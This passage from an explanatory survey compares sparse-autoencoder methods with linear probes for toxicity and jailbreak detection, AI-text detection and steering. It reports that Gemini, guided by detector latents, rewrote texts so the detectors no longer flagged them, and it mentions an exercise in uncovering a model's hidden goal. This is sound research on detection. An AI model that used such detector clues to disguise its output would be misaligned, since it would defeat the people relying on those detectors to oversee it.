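Here x_t is the activation at token t, and the sum in the denominator runs over all tokens s. The direction v measures the property, and q determines how much each token counts. In the comment example, the probe can learn to give the insult most of the weight.

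An earlier version of their study, published as a post, was more favourable to SAEs. Kantamneni and Engels later corrected the post, explaining that the attention probe had removed most of the SAE's advantage.

Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against using this result to dismiss Gallifant and colleagues' study, because the two studies also differ in their tasks, classifiers and choice of latents. Gallifant and colleagues used the whole dictionary, while the other study used at most 128 latents. Testing an attention probe on the toxicity and jailbreak data would show whether the SAE helped there.

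Gallifant and colleagues also tested toxicity detection in several languages. Classifiers trained on English scored 15% to 20% lower in other languages than classifiers trained on those languages. They also tried to predict from a question whether the Gemma 2 9B chat model would answer it correctly. With the right background information in the prompt, the F1 was above 0.8. Latents from the 2B model worked about as well as those from the 9B model. Because the 2B latents are computed without the 9B model's internal states, these classifiers may depend mainly on properties of the question, such as how hard it is.

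Goodfire's *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection* argues that published tests may underrate how well SAE probes work in practice, because they use clean labels and training texts that resemble the test texts. That description only partly fits the studies it cites. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried false labels and changed texts, and the DeepMind team's main test used new datasets and jailbreaks.

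### Toxicity rules and overlapping benchmarks

*Qwen-Scope* presents SAEs as tools for developing models as well as for detection. One use is a toxicity classifier that needs no further training. The paper compares toxic and harmless examples to find latents that respond mainly to the toxic ones, then applies a simple rule to those latents. It reports an F1 above 0.90 and finds that latents chosen with English examples also help in other languages.

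An F1 above 0.90 is good, but if half of the texts are toxic, labelling every text toxic already gives an F1 of 0.67, with 50% precision and 100% recall. The latent-based rule also needs labelled examples to choose its latents, so the fair comparison is with a linear probe trained on the same examples. The latent-based rule's practical advantage is that a person can read each latent's label and remove one that responds to, say, the name of a minority rather than an insult.

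Another use is to find out how much the questions in a benchmark (a standard test for language models) repeat each other. Let F(x) be the set of latents active at the last token of question x. The set for a whole benchmark D is the union

F(D) = F(x₁) ∪ F(x₂) ∪ … ∪ F(x_N)

If a small share of the questions already activates most of F(D), the rest add little that is new. For example, if 1,000 questions activate 5,000 different latents and the first 100 activate 4,500, the other 900 add only 500. The same sets can also show how much two benchmarks overlap, and only the reader model has to be run on them.

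The Qwen team illustrates repetition with two questions from different maths benchmarks, one asking what percentage of some spools of thread are blue and the other what percentage of some socks are red. An ordinary embedding would probably also place them close together, so it is the natural baseline for this measure. Two questions can activate the same latents but differ in difficulty. A smaller benchmark is good enough if it ranks models in the same order as the full one, and checking that requires running the models.

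### Detecting text written by AI

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) presents detectors that use one model to analyze text written by others. Gemma 2 2B processes a text, and SAEs at four layers record the highest value of each latent. A logistic regression then classifies the text as written by a person or an AI. The training data came from people and 39 language models.

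Dugan and colleagues compared three versions of the detector. The first used the original Gemma Scope SAEs, and the second used SAEs trained further on the detection texts. For the third, they trained Gemma itself to detect AI text and then adapted the SAEs to it. The table shows F1 in percent on texts from the same sources as the training data and from new sources. In the last column, the detector could use only latents whose labels predicted their activations well.

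| Detector | Same sources | New sources | New sources, well-labelled latents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of words, punctuation and grammar | 77.9 | 72.0 | – |
| Gemma trained as a detector | 98.0 | 75.2 | – |
| Original SAEs | 91.4 | 88.9 | 80.9 |
| Further-trained SAEs | 92.6 | 92.2 | 92.2 |
| SAEs for the trained Gemma | 97.5 | 76.1 | 75.4 |

The two versions based on the original Gemma were worse on familiar sources but much better on new ones. Training Gemma for the task had apparently made it rely on details of the training texts, and SAEs attached to the trained Gemma had the same weakness. Those SAEs reconstructed the trained Gemma's activations better than the further-trained SAEs reconstructed the original Gemma's, so good reconstruction did not predict good detection.

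These results do not yet show that the SAE is responsible for the advantage, because the baselines did not include a linear probe on the original Gemma's raw activations. Dugan and colleagues suspect that a model learns directions for AI-written text during pretraining, and they cite Quaremba and colleagues (2026), in which linear probes detected such text robustly. A probe on raw activations might therefore do just as well.

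The second dataset consisted of peer reviews of scientific papers. All the trained detectors were nearly perfect on reviews by the AI model they had been trained to recognise. Detectors trained on reviews by Llama 3.1 70B generally did worse on reviews by Qwen, Claude and Gemini.

The latents help show why. In the version based on the trained Gemma, one latent for GPT-4o's reviews responded to double colons after bold headings. It was active in over 54,000 of the AI reviews but only 11 human ones. A latent for Llama's reviews responded to opening square brackets. Such habits can identify one model almost perfectly but be absent from another. Other latents responded to wording, such as "seem" or "seems", which was much more common in human reviews.

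To check whether the labels describe what the detectors use, Dugan and colleagues had Gemini rewrite AI texts from the first dataset. General instructions to sound more human changed the verdict on 5% to 21% of the texts, depending on the instructions and the detector. When Gemini saw the active latents and their labels over up to three rounds, the verdict changed on 53% to 63%. The labels evidently describe clues that affect the detectors' verdicts. Students could therefore use them to contest a false accusation of using AI, but also to evade detection.

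### Steering by label and by effect

For steering, a simple baseline is to add the difference in means between texts with a property and texts without it, calculated like the refusal direction. The SAE version adds the direction of a chosen latent instead. *Qwen-Scope* writes this as

h′ = h + αd

where h is the activation, d is the latent's direction and α sets the strength. A negative α suppresses the feature.

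The benchmark *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many such methods for detecting and steering concepts in Gemma 2 models. Prompting steered best, followed by further training of the model. The difference in means was among the best methods for detection. SAEs were not competitive at either task. Smith and colleagues cite this result as one reason for giving SAE research a lower priority.

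*CLaS-Bench* (Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for steering Llama 3.1 8B to answer in a chosen language. Its score combines whether the answer is in the right language with whether it is relevant. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, the difference in means scored 84.5 when calculated on raw activations and 42.3 when calculated with an SAE.

The raw difference always includes something that the SAE version lacks. Each activation is the sum of its reconstruction and the reconstruction error e, so the difference between two averages is

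difference in activations = D × (difference in latents) + difference in errors

where D is the decoder matrix. If the SAE fails to reconstruct part of what separates French from English text, the SAE version leaves that part out. But Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the two scores come from different layers, 20 for the raw version and 25 for the SAE. The gap of 42 points shows which complete method worked better, not how much of the difference is due to the SAE.

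Another problem is the choice of latent. *AxBench* took its concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope latents, which describe when a latent is active rather than how it affects the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) therefore scored latents separately for how well they match patterns in the input and how clearly they affect the output. Few latents scored highly on both. After removing latents with little effect on the output, SAE steering worked two to three times as well and became competitive with methods that use labelled examples. Some of the earlier failures therefore came from the choice of latent, and a latent that works well for counting a property in texts may work poorly for producing it.

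*Qwen-Scope* describes two successful cases of steering. In the first, a Qwen3 model answered an English question partly in Chinese, and its most active latents included one for Chinese text. Suppressing that latent removed the Chinese. In the second, activating a latent for classical Chinese made the model continue a modern story in a classical style. Each is a single example, and the obvious baseline for the second is a prompt asking for classical Chinese.

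The Qwen team also used the latents in training, where prompting can't replace them. They penalized latents for particular languages, which discouraged the model from switching languages unexpectedly. Endless repetition rarely occurs on its own, so they used repetition latents to produce repetitive answers and then trained the model to avoid them.

Steering can also damage other abilities. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, strengthening latents for refusal made a model more resistant to jailbreaks but lowered its scores on several benchmarks, even for harmless inputs. A test that counts only refusals would not have detected this drop.

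### Keeping the reconstruction error

Researchers who change a latent and observe the result have two ways to put the edited activation back into the model. They can decode the edited list of latents and use the new reconstruction, or they can leave the original activation in place and add only the change. If z is the original list of latents and z′ the edited one, the second method gives

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

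The original activation is h = b + Dz + e, where b is the decoder's offset. Substituting this gives h′ = b + Dz′ + e, so the reconstruction error e stays in the activation. The first method gives only b + Dz′, which leaves out the error.

In the toy recipe, suppose a researcher sets "instructions" from 2.0 to 0. The two methods give

keeping the error: (1.6, 1.3, 3.0) − 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.4, −0.3, 3.0)

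decoding only: 3.0 × (0, 0, 1) = (0, 0, 3.0)

The faint safety warning is in the error, so the first edit keeps it and the second removes it. If the chatbot then left out the warning, the researcher might conclude that the "instructions" feature had produced it.

Steering with h + αd keeps the autoencoder's reconstruction error because it adds to the activation h instead of replacing it. Experiments that set a latent to zero often need to add this error back. Researchers can test for the problem by decoding the latents without changing any of them and running the model on the result. Any change in the model's output then comes from the lost error.

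Keeping the error does not make the edited activation normal for the model. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work by Makelov and colleagues in which an edit changed the answer through a route the model had not used before. They recommend comparing the edit with others of the same size, using values that occur naturally, and measuring effects on unrelated behaviour.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, accept that SAEs may be worse at detecting and steering known concepts, but argue that these are the wrong tasks to judge them by. Both tasks require someone to name the concept first, such as "harmful intent". SAEs are more useful for finding concepts that no one has specified in advance, for example when researchers want to know which unexpected properties of a medical record predict an illness. In similar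 work described by Dugan and colleagues, Movva and colleagues found that headlines expressing surprise attracted more readers.

The question-mark latent supports this argument. Nobody at Google DeepMind had considered that question marks might be a problem, and a linear probe would have used them without any visible sign. The researchers were unsure whether they would have noticed the problem without the SAE.

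But discoveries made with SAEs also need to be compared with baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE latents to find problems in two of their datasets. In a grammar dataset, a latent for ungrammatical text often disagreed with the official labels, and about a quarter of those labels were wrong by majority vote of three language models. In another dataset, a latent for full stops distinguished AI text from human text because more of the AI texts ended with one. They later found both problems with ordinary logistic regression too. For the full stops, they ran the logistic regression probe over millions of tokens from the Pile and looked at where it responded most.

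The SAE still has an advantage in such cases because it lists several clues separately, often with existing labels. A linear probe combines every clue into one direction, so the texts that score highest on it may reveal only the most important clue. Both methods start from texts that someone has already sorted into two groups, though, which makes the search easier than finding a concept in unsorted texts.

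When the texts have no labelled groups, the alternative to an SAE is a language model that reads them. The SAE's clearest advantage over the language model was in finding rare combinations of properties. Marks notes that in an exercise where teams had to uncover a model's hidden goal, searching the model's training data by meaning was also a good baseline. The evidence therefore supports SAEs as one useful method of discovery, but not as the best one in general.

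SAEs also work well together with linear probes. Once an SAE has suggested a concept, people can collect examples of it and train a probe to detect it. The DeepMind project did much the same, using the SAE to clean the training data and getting its best detector from raw activations.

Marks is more interested in a case between the two, where people know what they want to remove but have no data that isolates it. For example, with the classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses, someone can read the labels of its latents and remove those about gender without any examples of female professors. But deleting gendered words from the texts also worked well on that task. A member of the DeepMind team also doubts that such cases will be common, since people who have the resources to interpret a model can usually collect the missing examples.
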